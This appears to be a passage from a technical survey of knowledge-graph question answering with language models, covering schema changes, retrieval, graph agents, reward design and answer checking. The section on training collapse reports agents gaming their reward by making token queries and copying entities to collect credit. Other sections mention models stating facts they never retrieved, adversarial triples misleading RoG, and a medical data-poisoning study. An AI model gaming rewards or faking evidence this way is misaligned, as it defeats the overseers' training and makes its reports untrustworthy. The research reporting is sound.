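A system can avoid relying on some out-of-date descriptions by inspecting the graph itself. *AutoSchema* (Zhang and Tsuda, 2026) gives a graph agent four tools for this. One summarises the types and relations in a graph, with example values. Another finds an entity by name, a third lists the relations and values around an entity, and the last looks for links between two graphs. For the question about Ana's brother, the agent could look up Ana, see two triples with the relation "sibling", look up Boris and Clara, and find their genders. It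 could then write the correct query without having seen the schema beforehand.

Zhang and Tsuda compared AutoSchema with TogoMCP, which gives the agent a prepared file on each graph. A language model helps draft the files, and people check them. They tested both systems with two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B. On 559 questions that each needed one biomedical graph, AutoSchema did better than TogoMCP with both models, but it answered only 26% and 28% of the single-answer questions correctly.

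One example shows how a prepared file can mislead an agent. With TogoMCP, the agent followed a relation pattern that didn't exist in the graph and kept trying until it ran out of steps. With AutoSchema, it inspected the entities and found the right path. Zhang and Tsuda caution that the example doesn't show how often this failure happens.

Inspecting the graph takes extra requests, but it can prevent failed attempts. Across the main tests, the average number of tool calls per question fell from 12.9 to 11.1 with gpt-oss-120b and from 9.2 to 8.3 with Gemma. Gemma's response times were similar, at 76 seconds with AutoSchema and 74 with TogoMCP. The extra requests put more load on public databases and may reveal the user's search terms to the people who run them.

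AutoSchema saves its summary of a graph after first use and updates it only when someone asks it to. After the change to "sibling", an old summary would still list "brother" while the tool that inspects Ana would show "sibling", so the agent would have to decide which to use.

SAGA, which the same researchers describe in Zhang and Tsuda (2026), in *SAGA*, relies more heavily on a stored schema. Before it answers any questions, it builds an index of the types of entity that each relation can apply to. When the agent inspects an entity, SAGA hides the relations that don't fit. It keeps relation p for entity e if

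domain(p) is unknown, or domain(p) and types(e) overlap,

where domain(p) is the set of types that p can start from and types(e) is the set of types recorded for e. Ghent is a city and "sibling" applies to people, so the agent would not see "sibling" as an option for Ghent.

With gpt-oss-120b, SAGA's F1 was 2.4 to 20.3 points higher than that of SPINACH, a similar agent without the filter, on all six sets of Wikidata questions. On one set, the share of queries that returned nothing fell from 75.5% to 27.0%. SAGA needed about as many steps as SPINACH or fewer. But the filter also hid 37.9% of the relations that the reference queries used, often because the schema's rules were too strict or classified an entity differently. Edits like Wikidata's 2014 change to its gender classes could make such a filter hide valid relations.

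Zhang and Tsuda also tested SAGA with some or all of the schema's rules removed. Its average F1 on four question sets was 48.6 with all the rules and 46.1 with none, but only 43.8 with three quarters of them. An incomplete schema may therefore be worse than no schema, although the scores varied a lot between question sets. The test didn't include outdated rules, which might do more harm than missing ones.

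### Evidence from SQL databases

Researchers have studied schema changes more directly in ordinary databases, which store data in tables and use the query language SQL. That evidence is only analogous, since an SQL query that names a missing table produces an error, which a model can use to try to fix the query, while a SPARQL query with an old relation returns nothing, without an error.

In *EvoSchema*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) kept a set of questions fixed and changed the database in ten ways: adding, removing, renaming, splitting or merging either columns or tables. They tested models such as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Code Llama. Changes to tables hurt the models' results much more than changes to columns. Training a model on the same questions with many different schemas improved its results by up to 33 points on some kinds of change, presumably because it had to read the schema instead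 of memorising one layout.

The change from "brother" and "sister" to "sibling" is like merging two tables and adding a column to tell their rows apart. In *Same Data, Different Schemas*, Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026) tested choices of this kind by building ten databases with the same contents for an invented social media site. Some kept each type of account in its own table, while others put all accounts in one table with a column for the type. Four leading language models often wrote queries whose answers to the same question differed greatly from one database to another.

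The models had the current schema in these tests, so the problem wasn't out-of-date information. Adding a description of the design behind all ten databases helped only somewhat. Kanchinadam and colleagues compared the answers with each other, not with a correct answer, so matching answers could both be wrong. Their results suggest that giving a model the new schema won't always restore the answers it gave before a change.

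### Moving to a different graph

When a model is used with a different graph, all the relation names it has learned may be wrong. Wikidata's code for "sibling" is P3373, but a graph for mathematical research data uses P620, according to MaRDI portal's *sibling (P620)*. A model that has memorised Wikidata's codes would write a query that looks right but finds nothing, or finds something unrelated if the new graph uses P3373 for another relation.

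Fine-tuning on questions and queries works less well when relation names are meaningless codes. Fitch cites a study in which this approach reached 61% on DBpedia, which has readable names, but only 13% on Wikidata. Results are better when training teaches the query language and the prompt supplies the schema. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on ten databases and tested it on six others. Its accuracy in GQL rose from 16.0% to 45.1%. That is close to the 48.4% scored by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best of the large models tested without examples. The test databases could use different relations from the training databases because the model could read them in its prompt.

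SAGA needs no training, so it can work with a new graph after indexing it. It had an F1 of 58.1 on GrailQA, compared with 47.0 for SPINACH. GrailQA is a set of Freebase questions designed partly to test relations that don't appear in the training questions. The scores also cover questions with familiar relations, so they don't show how well SAGA handles unseen relations alone.

Zhang and Tsuda tried AutoSchema on a chemistry graph that had no prepared file. Creating and checking such a file for TogoMCP took 28 minutes and about 222,000 input and output tokens, while AutoSchema built its index in 37 seconds without a language model. With Gemma, AutoSchema answered 39.4% of the single-answer questions correctly, compared with 27.3% for TogoMCP. The whole set had only 39 questions, so the gap is four or five answers at most, and there was only one run. AutoSchema was slower on this graph, at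 about 22 minutes per question compared with 18. On a second graph with a simpler structure, the two systems were equally accurate.

### Has anyone tested a real graph as it changes?

None of these experiments runs the same questions on a real knowledge graph before and after its schema changes. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) comes close because it compares two dated copies of Wikidata, but it does this to find new and updated facts and turn them into questions that a model is unlikely to answer from memory. It therefore tests whether a system can find recent facts, not whether its queries still work after the schema changes.

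*The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) tests agents on successive versions of a system, in which data, schemas and tools appear, change or disappear. However, a program generates these versions, and they aren't copies of a real knowledge graph. Zhang and Tsuda's "longitudinal" test of AutoSchema uses biomedical questions from six different years, but its graphs don't come from different years.

Wikidata would be a good place to run the missing test, since its full editing history is public. Researchers could load copies from before and after the change to "sibling", run the same questions about people's brothers on both, and count the answers each system lost. They would need to leave out anyone whose family facts were also edited in between, so that only the new schema could explain a different answer.

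## What goes wrong when retrieval and reasoning are separate steps?

A lookup can fail even when the graph is complete and its schema hasn't changed. In the original family graph, a one-pass retriever, which picks all its triples before the model starts to answer, might find (Ana, brother, Boris) and (Boris, born in, Ghent) but miss (Ghent, country, Belgium). The model could still answer "Belgium" if it had learned from its training text that Ghent is in Belgium. That answer would be correct and would score full marks on both Hit@1 and F1, even though the retrieved triples don't support it.

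Here the model's memory made up for the triple the retriever missed. The system couldn't go back for it because retrieval had ended before reasoning began.

### Choosing triples before the reasoning starts

Ana's question doesn't mention Boris or Ghent, so a retriever that compares (Ghent, country, Belgium) with the question alone lacks the fact that makes the triple relevant.

Liu and colleagues give a similar example, a question about the home city of someone who collaborated with the artist of "Empire State of Mind". The path to the answer includes a triple that links Alicia Keys to New York City by the relation "related to". That triple looks like noise by itself, since "related to" could mean almost anything. It becomes useful only once the search has reached Alicia Keys. Conversely, a triple can resemble the question and add nothing, which may be why some systems in MissDiag did better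 after losing triples near the question's entities.

Collecting everything within a fixed distance avoids these judgements but fails when the answer is further away. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) describes a system that searches a graph to a depth of two. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that need two to four hops, the graph helped with two-hop questions but increasingly failed on those that needed more hops, because the retrieved subgraph often didn't contain the whole path.

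A model can also mistake a gap in the retrieved triples for a gap in the graph. In a case from *NGDBench* (2026), the task was to find which steps could be reached from one step of a computing task by following the relation "followed by". Microsoft's GraphRAG retrieved a triple that led to the starting step but not the chain of steps after it. The model concluded that nothing followed that step, although the correct answer listed four others. This is the closed-world assumption again, applied to a small selection of triples that nobody claimed was complete.

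### Splitting the question

One remedy is to split the question into smaller ones and search for each in turn. The question about Ana's brother becomes "Who is Ana's brother?", "Where was he born?" and "Which country is that in?" If the system answers each one before searching for the next, it can search for Ghent by name in the last step.

Six, de Chalendar and Dufraisse (2026), in *The Structure-Content Trade-off in Knowledge Graph Retrieval*, tested how closely the search should follow the smaller questions. They scored every entity and triple with a mixture:

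score = (1 − α) × similarity to the whole question + α × similarity to the subquestion

Suppose (Ghent, country, Belgium) has a similarity of 0.3 to the whole question and 0.9 to the last subquestion, while (Ana, parent, Dora) has 0.5 and 0.1. The triple about Dora ranks higher with α = 0 (0.5 to 0.3), but the triple about Ghent ranks higher with α = 0.5 (0.6 to 0.3).

For each subquestion, the system extracted a connected subgraph using G-Retriever's method of prizes and costs. It then merged the subgraphs and gave the result to LLaMA 2, a model from 2023. Raising α brought in more relevant material, but the merged graph was disconnected more often. For example, if the second search retrieved a different Boris, his birthplace would have no link to Ana.

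Accuracy on WebQSP and CWQ was highest when α was between about 0.3 and 0.7. The differences were small, with every CWQ score between roughly 54% and 58.5%, and the CWQ test used only 1,000 questions, so part of the pattern may be chance. With α = 1, the model answered 55% of questions correctly when the merged graph was connected and 48% when it wasn't. Six and colleagues call disconnection a key cause of failure, but acknowledge that poor subquestions could explain some of the gap. *DAGR* (Six, Dufraisse and de Chalendar, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reported that disconnected graphs were rare. Repairing them all would therefore raise the overall score only slightly.

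Splitting the question also adds a step that can go wrong. Six and colleagues checked 200 sets of subquestions by hand and rated about a fifth of them weak or poor, even with the largest of the three models they tried for this step.

### When the evidence is there and the answer is still wrong

Suppose a question needs three steps and a system gets each one right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all three right 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time. If it must also link entities before the search and interpret the triples afterward, each with the same accuracy, it gets all five steps right 59% of the time.

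Real errors aren't independent. A wrong choice by the entity linker spoils every later step, while a second route through the graph, or the model's memory, can make up for a missing triple. The calculation still shows why a system can do well on each step in isolation but poorly on long questions.

The last step, reasoning from the retrieved material, can be the weakest. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026) reports that the retrieved material contained the answer to 77.2% of MuSiQue questions, but a model with 8 billion weights answered only 23.6% of all the questions correctly. Even if every correct answer came from the retrieved material, the model answered less than a third of the questions that material covered. A model with 70 billion weights and a prompt that structured its reasoning around SPARQL answered 53.2% of the covered questions correctly.

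On HotpotQA, a set of two-hop questions, retrieval covered 90.8% of the questions, and the same large model answered 83.9% of those correctly. Wrong answers to covered questions therefore account for about 15% of all questions, and answers missing from the retrieved material account for at most 9%. Retrieval thus seems to cause fewer than half of the remaining errors, although *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG*, which reports these figures, attributes most of them to retrieval.

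These results seem to conflict with those on KGQAGen-10k, where finding the right triples mattered more than having a better model, but the two experiments gave the models different material. On KGQAGen-10k, the models that did well received the needed triples and almost nothing else. Here, a question counted as covered if the answer appeared anywhere in the retrieved material, even when facts needed to reach it were missing. On a stricter measure that also required those facts, coverage of the three question sets was 88.2%, 66.0% and 69.4%. Reasoning still caused most of the errors in five of the six combinations of model and question set, so a retriever can score well on coverage and leave the model with a hard reasoning problem.

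### When the graph and the model's memory disagree

Suppose Boris is well known, and much of a model's training text gives Lille as his birthplace, but the graph gives Ghent. A model that receives the graph's triple has to choose between the two cities, even if the prompt doesn't mention a conflict.

Experiments disagree about whether models usually follow the retrieved text or their own memory when the two conflict. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) cites one study in which models gave up their own answer for the retrieved text about 60% of the time, and another in which they kept to memory in more than 80% of cases involving popular entities. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes such differences to the model's confidence. According to the 2024 research it summarises, models rely on memory for well-known facts and defer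 to the retrieved text when unsure.

This is a problem for anyone who uses a graph to keep facts up to date. A model will probably use a triple about an obscure supplier because it learned nothing in training that contradicts it. When an editor corrects a fact about a famous person, the model is more likely to keep giving the old answer, even though the system retrieved the new one.

Most of this research used passages of text. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* tested graphs by substituting complete subgraphs, and F1 was on average 0.068 lower than with no graph. Two of the six models showed no drop, so the models evidently didn't follow whatever graph they received. The paper also cites a much larger effect in RoG, whose F1 fell from 70% to 38% when researchers added triples designed to mislead it. RoG's developers had fine-tuned its language model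 to answer from retrieved paths, which may have made it easier to mislead.

Telling a model whether to use a passage or its own memory helps less than one might expect. In *Task Matters* (2025), every model did worse when it had to follow a passage that contradicted its memory, except on tasks that required no knowledge. When the task called only for the model's own knowledge, contradictory passages still lowered scores, and plausible passages did more harm than implausible ones.

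A model can also rely too heavily on retrieved text. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) traced how this text influenced models' internal activity as they generated answers, and found that many wrong answers came from relying heavily on it without properly processing the question. Training or prompting a model to follow the graph more closely would make this kind of error more likely.

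*TruthfulRAG* (2025) describes a way to detect conflicts by comparing the model's uncertainty with and without a path from the graph:

change = entropy with the path − entropy without it

Entropy is zero when the model is certain and rises as it spreads its probability over more answers. Suppose the model, from memory, gives France a probability of 0.9 and Belgium 0.1, which is an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the path leaves it evenly split between the two, the entropy is 1 bit, and the rise of 0.53 bits suggests a conflict.

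The change in entropy can miss a conflict. If the path reverses the model's probabilities, so that Belgium gets 0.9 and France 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 again and the change is zero, although the model has switched answers. A system should therefore compare the answers as well. Finding a conflict also doesn't show whether the model or the graph is correct. TruthfulRAG aims to make the model follow the graph, which helps only when the graph is correct.

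### Right answers that hide a failed search

A failed search doesn't lower the score when the model's memory agrees with the graph or correctly fills a gap. In *TRIAGE*, TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer (2026) measured how often this happened in a small experiment. They wrote 96 questions, mostly of the form "how are X and Y related?", about a graph with 2,839 triples. They ran five retrievers on every question, giving 480 cases, and mistral-small-3.2, an open model from 2025, wrote the answers.

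| Share of the question's entities retrieved | Cases | All answer entities retrieved | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than half | 70 | 44.3% | 77.1% |
| Half or more, but not all | 165 | 45.5% | 84.2% |
| All | 245 | 98.4% | 91.4% |

In the first two rows, the retriever found the complete answer less than half the time, but the model was right about four times out of five. The last column alone would suggest that retrieval was working quite well.

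TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues attribute the difference to parametric memory, which probably explains most of it. But the two columns also use different standards. Retrieval counted as successful only if it found every entity in the reference answer, while the model's answer counted as correct if it named any one of them. Some of the correct answers may therefore have come from partly successful searches.

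They suggest checking the search before the model answers. If the question mentions two entities, a program can test, without having the right answer, whether both are in the retrieved subgraph and whether a path connects them. When no path connected any of the question's entities, the subgraph contained the full answer 54.8% of the time, compared with 93.2% when at least one pair was connected. The check doesn't distinguish relevant paths from irrelevant ones. It is also of little use for Ana's question, which names only one entity.

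### Letting the model search as it reasons

Graph agents avoid the problem of one-pass retrieval because they can choose each query after seeing the earlier results. Three of the best-known agents do this in different ways.

Think-on-Graph (ToG) uses beam search, which keeps a few promising partial paths at each step and drops the rest. Starting from Ana, a language model would rank the relations "brother" and "parent". If it kept only "brother", the search would move to Boris, and the model would then rank the relations recorded for him. Plan-on-Graph (PoG) splits the question into smaller goals, keeps a memory of what it has found, and reviews its progress to correct the search. Neither method requires training.

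KG-R1 trains the agent through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at many questions and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that KG-R1, built on the small model Qwen2.5-3B, answered more accurately than multi-module systems that used larger models, while generating fewer tokens. It also kept its accuracy on graphs it hadn't trained on. KG-R1's reward depends on the final answer and whether each action was valid, but not on whether the agent found the evidence.

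An agent that can see intermediate results may still not use them. In *Clearing the FoG*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked ToG and PoG to name an airline that uses Embraer 195 aircraft and whose home airport is named after Margaret Kenyatta's father. Both correctly answered Kenya Airways. ToG correctly found that the father was Jomo Kenyatta, but then looked up what Kenya was named after instead of what was named after him. It spent the next two rounds on Mount Kenya, the country it is in and that country's capital. PoG stopped after retrieving a single triple, which linked the aircraft to Kenya Airways. It then stated that the airline was based at Jomo Kenyatta International Airport, which was true, but it had not looked this up.

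Sun and colleagues chose this example to make their own agent look good, but their measurements on whole question sets support the same conclusion. They used GTSQA, which has 1,622 test questions about Wikidata and a list of the triples that support each answer. ToG and PoG ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. At least 9.2% of PoG's correct answers never appeared in anything the graph returned. This minimum follows from the totals, because PoG answered 39.3% of the questions correctly but the graph returned a right answer for only 35.7%. The true share is higher if the graph sometimes returned the right answer and PoG still gave a wrong one.

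Agents that search a graph help much more when the model doesn't already know the answer. Models can often answer questions about well-known facts without searching. On WikiWebQuestions, a set of real users' questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 68.1% with no graph. ToG raised this to 72.8% and PoG to 71.9%, so most of their correct answers may not have depended on the graph. On GTSQA, where GPT-4o-mini scored at most 20.2% without a graph, ToG reached 42.4%.

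Searching in turns also takes many language model calls. Six and colleagues report in *DAGR* that ToG made an average of 22.6 calls per CWQ question and PoG made 13.3, compared with 4.8 for their own system, which splits the question before searching. Li and colleagues report only six to eight calls for ToG, which suggests that the number depends on the settings and the questions. With LLaMA 2 (13B), the system in *DAGR* scored 58.1% on CWQ, about the same as the 57.1% reported for ToG with ChatGPT.

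### Allowing only paths that exist

Graph-constrained decoding joins the steps more tightly by using the graph to restrict what the model can write. A system called GCR stores the graph's paths in a trie, a tree in which paths with the same beginning share a branch. The family graph would give a trie like this:

- Ana
  - brother → Boris → born in → Ghent → country → Belgium
  - parent → Dora → child → Boris → born in → Ghent → country → Belgium

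As the model writes a path, a program finds the model's current position in the trie and blocks every continuation the trie doesn't contain at that point. After "Ana → brother →", the program allows only "Boris", so the model can't invent a brother called Carl. After "Ana →", the model still has to choose between "brother" and "parent" based on its understanding of the question.

The method guarantees that every path exists in the graph. It doesn't guarantee that the path answers the question. Sun and colleagues give two examples of real paths that a checking model rejected:

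| Question | Path in the graph | What it fails to show |
|---|---|---|
| Who was the prime minister of Pakistan in 1999? | From a politician to the office of prime minister | That the politician held the office in 1999 |
| What town did Justin Bieber grow up in? | From Justin Bieber to Canada, and from Waterloo to Canada | That he lived in Waterloo |

A decoder that permits any existing path would let the model write both. These errors may even be harder to spot than an invented triple, because someone who looks up each step will find it in the graph.

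The restriction can also block a correct path if the graph is incomplete. Without (Ghent, country, Belgium), the model couldn't write a path to Belgium. This is useful if the system should answer only from the graph, as long as the model can decline to answer instead of picking another permitted path.

### FoG: rewarding the evidence

Sun and colleagues designed FoG, an agent from October 2026, to retrieve the evidence for its answers as well as the answers. They distinguish between correct, reached and supported answers, as the table about Ana's brother does, and they blame agents' missing evidence on training. When an agent gets its full reward for a correct answer, training doesn't encourage it to look up the steps it already remembers.

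To reward evidence, the training program needs to know which triples each question requires. These are hard to recover for existing questions, so Sun and colleagues wrote new ones backwards from the answer. A larger model, Kimi-K2, starts with a one-step question about Wikidata and then hides the entities it names. For the family graph, this would work as follows:

1. "Which country is Ghent in?" needs (Ghent, country, Belgium).
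2. Replacing "Ghent" with a description gives "Which country is Boris's birthplace in?", which also needs (Boris, born in, Ghent).
3. Replacing "Boris" gives "Which country is the birthplace of Ana's brother in?", which also needs (Ana, brother, Boris).

As the question grows, its answer stays the same and its list of supporting triples gets longer. A program then runs each question as a query to confirm that it returns the answer and not too many others. It also discards questions that name several entities when only some of them are needed to find the answer. The process started from 20,000 entities and produced 6,588 questions, with about 17 calls to Kimi-K2 for each.

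The agent, a small model, first learns from example searches by Kimi-K2. It then practises through reinforcement learning. It can use seven operations, such as listing an entity's relations or following one of them, for up to ten turns. The reward for an attempt is

0.7 × F1 + 0.3 × reached + 0.5 × valid + coverage,

where "reached" is 1 if the graph returned the right answer and 0 if it didn't, "valid" is the share of actions that worked, and "coverage" is the share of the supporting triples that the agent retrieved. The table shows the rewards for four attempts at Ana's question, assuming that the agent always answers "Belgium" and makes no invalid queries.

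| Triples retrieved | Reward without coverage | Coverage | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| brother, born in | 1.2 | 0.67 | 1.87 |
| country | 1.5 | 0.33 | 1.83 |
| brother, born in, country | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

Without the coverage term, an agent that remembers Ghent and looks up only its country earns as much as one that retrieves the whole chain. An agent that finds Boris and his birthplace but then answers from memory also earns nothing extra for those lookups. With the coverage term, only the complete search gets the full reward.

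The program credits each supporting triple to the turn that first retrieved it. When Sun and colleagues rewarded every retrieval instead, the share of the agent's queries that fetched a triple it already had rose from 8.6% to 29.4%, and coverage on GTSQA fell from 58.6% to 52.2%.

The table compares the agents on GTSQA. KG-R1 and FoG both used Qwen3-4B, an open model from 2025, and the same training data.

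| Agent | Answered correctly | Right answer returned by the graph | Supporting triples retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoG | 39.3% | 35.7% | 25.4% |
| ToG | 42.4% | 51.0% | 37.3% |
| KG-R1 | 47.7% | 61.4% | 54.1% |
| FoG | 50.5% | 65.3% | 58.6% |

FoG led on every measure, but its margin over KG-R1 was modest. KG-R1 missed 46% of the supporting triples and FoG missed 41%. These percentages are averages over questions, so they don't show how many answers had complete support.

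A better test of the reward is to remove it and leave everything else unchanged. Without it, coverage on GTSQA fell from 58.6% to 51.4%, and accuracy fell from 50.5% to 47.0%. These figures are averages of three training runs, which differed by only about half a point. On WikiWebQuestions, the reward raised coverage from 72.9% to 78.3%. Replacing it with a language model's rating of the agent's reasoning raised coverage by less than two points on either set, compared with using no reward of this kind. Sun and colleagues conclude that judging how plausible the reasoning looks is a weaker training signal than counting the triples.

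An agent that found another sound route to the answer would score lower, as with any measure of evidence coverage. On WikiWebQuestions, a language model also labelled which paths counted as support. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 93% of 200 paths, so the reference triples probably contain some errors.

Better retrieval didn't remove the failures in reasoning. The agent FoG retrieved a correct answer for 65.3% of GTSQA questions but answered only 50.5% of all questions correctly. For at least 14.8% of questions, it had a correct answer among its results and still answered wrongly. Choosing the right entity can be hard when a query returns a long list, but an agent that reasons between searches was supposed to be good at this.

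FoG's accuracy lead over KG-R1 grew from 1.4 points on one-hop GTSQA questions to 5.0 points on three-hop chains, then narrowed to 2.0 points on four-hop chains. None of the new training questions had more than three hops, which may explain the smaller lead on four-hop chains.

### Moving FoG to Freebase

Sun and colleagues also tested FoG on Freebase, which has different relation names from Wikidata, without further training. It scored 77.2% on WebQSP, while a version that had learned only from the example searches scored 71.6%. For comparison, they list 82.8% for KG-R1 and 85.7% for RoG, both trained on Freebase, and 82.6% for ToG with GPT-4.

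This is a respectable score for an agent with 4 billion weights on an unfamiliar graph. Sun and colleagues take it as a sign that the evidence reward teaches a general habit of searching before answering. The test doesn't establish that, because it measured accuracy, not coverage. The 5.6-point gain also came from the whole reinforcement learning stage, and they didn't repeat the Freebase test without the evidence reward. Zhang and colleagues found that only about half of a WebQSP sample had correct reference answers, which is another reason for caution.

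### When training collapses

Reinforcement learning can also teach an agent to stop using the graph. Sun and Kazakov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, to answer CWQ questions with four simple operations on Freebase (*Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*). Entities appeared as codes such as "m.0d3k14", and a failed query returned an empty list with no explanation. The table shows the results for some of the rewards they tried.

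| What the reward included | Answered correctly | Correct, with an entity from the graph in the answer | Queries per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final answer only | 0% | 0% | 0 to 1 |
| The answer and well-formed, sensible steps | 32.5% | 0.03% | 1.0 |
| The answer, varied operations and quoting a retrieved entity, after 250 steps | 39.5% | 9.6% | 3.0 |
| The same reward, after 300 steps | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |

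When rewarded for sensible steps, the agent learned to make one perfunctory query and then answer from memory. It always requested a list of an entity's relations, the only operation that never returned an empty result. Removing its access to the graph made no real difference to its results on a sample of 500 questions.

The reward for quoting a retrieved entity worked better at first. The share of questions that the agent answered correctly with an entity from the graph rose from 3.8% to 9.6%, then fell to zero within 50 training steps. Accuracy collapsed in all four runs. Sun and Kazakov suspect that the agent learned to make one query, copy any entity from the result into the answer, and stop, which earns the reward for quoting whether or not the answer is right. The total reward peaked after accuracy had collapsed, which fits that explanation.

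Even at its best, this agent used the graph less than its accuracy suggests. About three quarters of its correct answers contained no entity that the graph had returned. Missing facts can't explain this, because nearly all the questions had an answer within two hops in the graph.

Sun and Kazakov argue that this kind of interface gives a model too little to learn from. A failed Python program produces an error message naming the faulty line, while an empty list doesn't show whether the entity or the relation was wrong. Without special training for the task, GPT-4o got only 6.2% of 500 questions right using the interface, even with lenient scoring. But replacing the empty lists with plain English messages didn't prevent the collapse in either of two further runs. Requiring two different successful queries before giving the reward did prevent it, at least for the 300 to 400 steps those runs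 lasted.

FoG's reward prevents this particular shortcut, because copying an arbitrary entity doesn't retrieve the triples that the question needs. Sun and colleagues trained FoG's agent for 450 steps and report steadily rising rewards. The agent also worked with readable names and had more operations, so the comparison doesn't show whether the reward or the interface was responsible for the difference.

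## Can a graph be trusted to check a model's answers?

A system can also check the model's draft answer against the facts in a graph. This suits long answers, which make many claims that the question doesn't mention, and it works with any model because the checker needs only the finished text. But if the checker picks the wrong entity or relies on a false triple, it can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

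### Checking a draft claim by claim

Suppose a model writes, "Ana's brother Boris was born in Lyon, so he was born in France", while the family graph gives his birthplace as Ghent. A checker could handle this in five steps:

1. Split the draft into claims: Boris is Ana's brother, Boris was born in Lyon, and Lyon is in France.
2. Link the names in each claim to entities in the graph.
3. Query the graph for triples about those entities. This returns (Ana, brother, Boris) and (Boris, born in, Ghent), but nothing about Lyon.
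4. Compare the claims with the triples. The checker accepts the first claim, rejects the second because the schema allows only one birthplace, and flags the third as unverified.
5. Have the model rewrite the draft with Ghent in place of Lyon.

If the model changes only the city, the new draft implies that Ghent is in France, so the checker has to run again.

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023) call their version of this process KGR in *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucinations via Autonomous Knowledge Graph-based Retrofitting*. A language model does every step except fetching the triples, which come from Wikidata. One example question is about the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father. The draft answer correctly named Nicolas Chopin but gave 17 June 1771, while Wikidata has 15 April. KGR looked Nicolas up because the draft named him, whereas a search based on the question would start from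 Frédéric and might never reach Nicolas's date of birth.

They tested KGR on 50 questions from each of three sets. The table shows the percentage of exact matches with GPT-3.5.

| Method | Simple Question | Mintaka | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 22.0 | 42.9 | 18.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 10.0 | 53.1 | 24.5 |
| Draft checked against web pages | 12.0 | 51.0 | 30.6 |
| Graph facts retrieved before answering | 54.0 | 48.0 | 28.0 |
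| KGR | 58.0 | 53.1 | 32.7 |

KGR did best or tied for best on all three sets, but its lead over retrieving facts beforehand was only two or three questions on each. On Mintaka, it only tied with step-by-step reasoning without a graph. The gains on the two harder sets were larger with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. But Vicuna 13B, a small open model, got fewer exact matches on HotpotQA with KGR than with either other method.

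Most of KGR's failures came from finding the entities and selecting the triples, which are also weak points of ordinary lookup. On Mintaka, the model found 60% of the entities it needed, and fewer than half of all the entities it picked were right. It often picked common words such as "films", which brought in many useless triples.

Checking may be easier in a narrower subject such as medicine. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues screened medical models' output against biomedical knowledge graphs. The screen caught 91.9% of harmful content with an F1 of 85.7%, which implies that about one flag in five was a false alarm.

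Some claims match no triple in the graph. Some of these are opinions, such as "Microwaves are the best kitchen appliance", an example Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose give in *Towards LLM-KG Symbiosis for Reducing Factual Hallucinations*. Others are factual but missing from the graph, and a checker that deletes them makes the closed-world assumption, which treats anything absent from the graph as false. Dolci and colleagues describe FLEEK, a system that labels claims as supported, unsupported or questionable, so a user can at least see which ones the graph didn't settle.

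### Checking against rules

A checker can also test a claim against the schema. Suppose the schema requires "born in" to link a person to a city. The checker can then reject "Boris was born in Dora" because the graph records Dora as a person, even if nobody has entered Boris's birthplace. It can't reject "Boris was born in Lyon" by the same rule, since Lyon is a city. To reject that claim, it needs the recorded fact that Boris was born in Ghent and the rule that a person has only one birthplace.

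Even the first rejection depends on how the checker uses the rule. In a formal ontology, the rule is normally used to infer new facts, so (Boris, born in, Dora) would imply that Dora is a city. This is a contradiction only if the ontology also includes a rule that nothing can be both a person and a city. Many checkers instead use the rule to test the recorded data. They would reject the claim about Dora, but they would also reject a real birthplace recorded only as a "municipality" if nobody had entered that municipalities count as cities.

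Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, measured how well such rules judge the queries that graph agents write. They compared schemas from three sources:

- **Curated:** the ontology that the graph's maintainers publish.
- **Data-derived:** a program's summary of which types each relation connects in the graph, keeping only patterns that occur at least five times.
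- **Model-written:** an ontology that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote from that summary and some sample entities. For a second set, the researchers hid the real names so that the model couldn't easily recall the published ontology.

The main tests used part of UniProt, a graph about proteins. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and several open ones, each answered 210 questions three times. Of the 4,410 answers, 3,383 came with a query that the rules could check. About 15.5% of those 3,383 answers were wrong, so flagging them at random would be right about that often.

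| Check | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated schema | 18.9% | 16.8% | 17% |
| Data-derived schema | 8.2% | 3.5% | 30% |
| Model-written, first version | 6.7% | 3.2% | 28% |
| Model-written, second version | 8.6% | 6.6% | 19% |
| Model-written, third version | 43.4% | 24.3% | 25% |
| Model-written, names hidden | 5.0% | 1.8% | 34% |
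| Curated and data-derived together | 19.5% | 17.8% | 17% |
| Language model as judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 31% |
| Flag only empty results | 2.5% | 0.1% | 81% |

The curated schema's flags were right only 1.6 percentage points more often than random flags, a difference within the margin of error. The data-derived schema was more precise but missed more than 90% of wrong answers. The three model-written schemas were produced the same way, but one caught five to six times as many errors as the others and raised far more false alarms.

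Most of the errors that the rules missed were like "born in Lyon". The agents followed the wrong path through the graph or applied the wrong filter, but every type in the query fitted the schema. Tests with planted errors show the same limit. The curated schema caught 3.1% of the errors made by replacing an entity in a correct query with another of the same type, and the data-derived schema caught 5.8%. Neither caught any errors that changed the query's meaning, such as asking for the largest value instead of the smallest. Both did much better on invented names, but most of those queries returned nothing anyway. Retrying after every empty result caught 79.2% of all planted errors, more than any single schema, with no false alarms.

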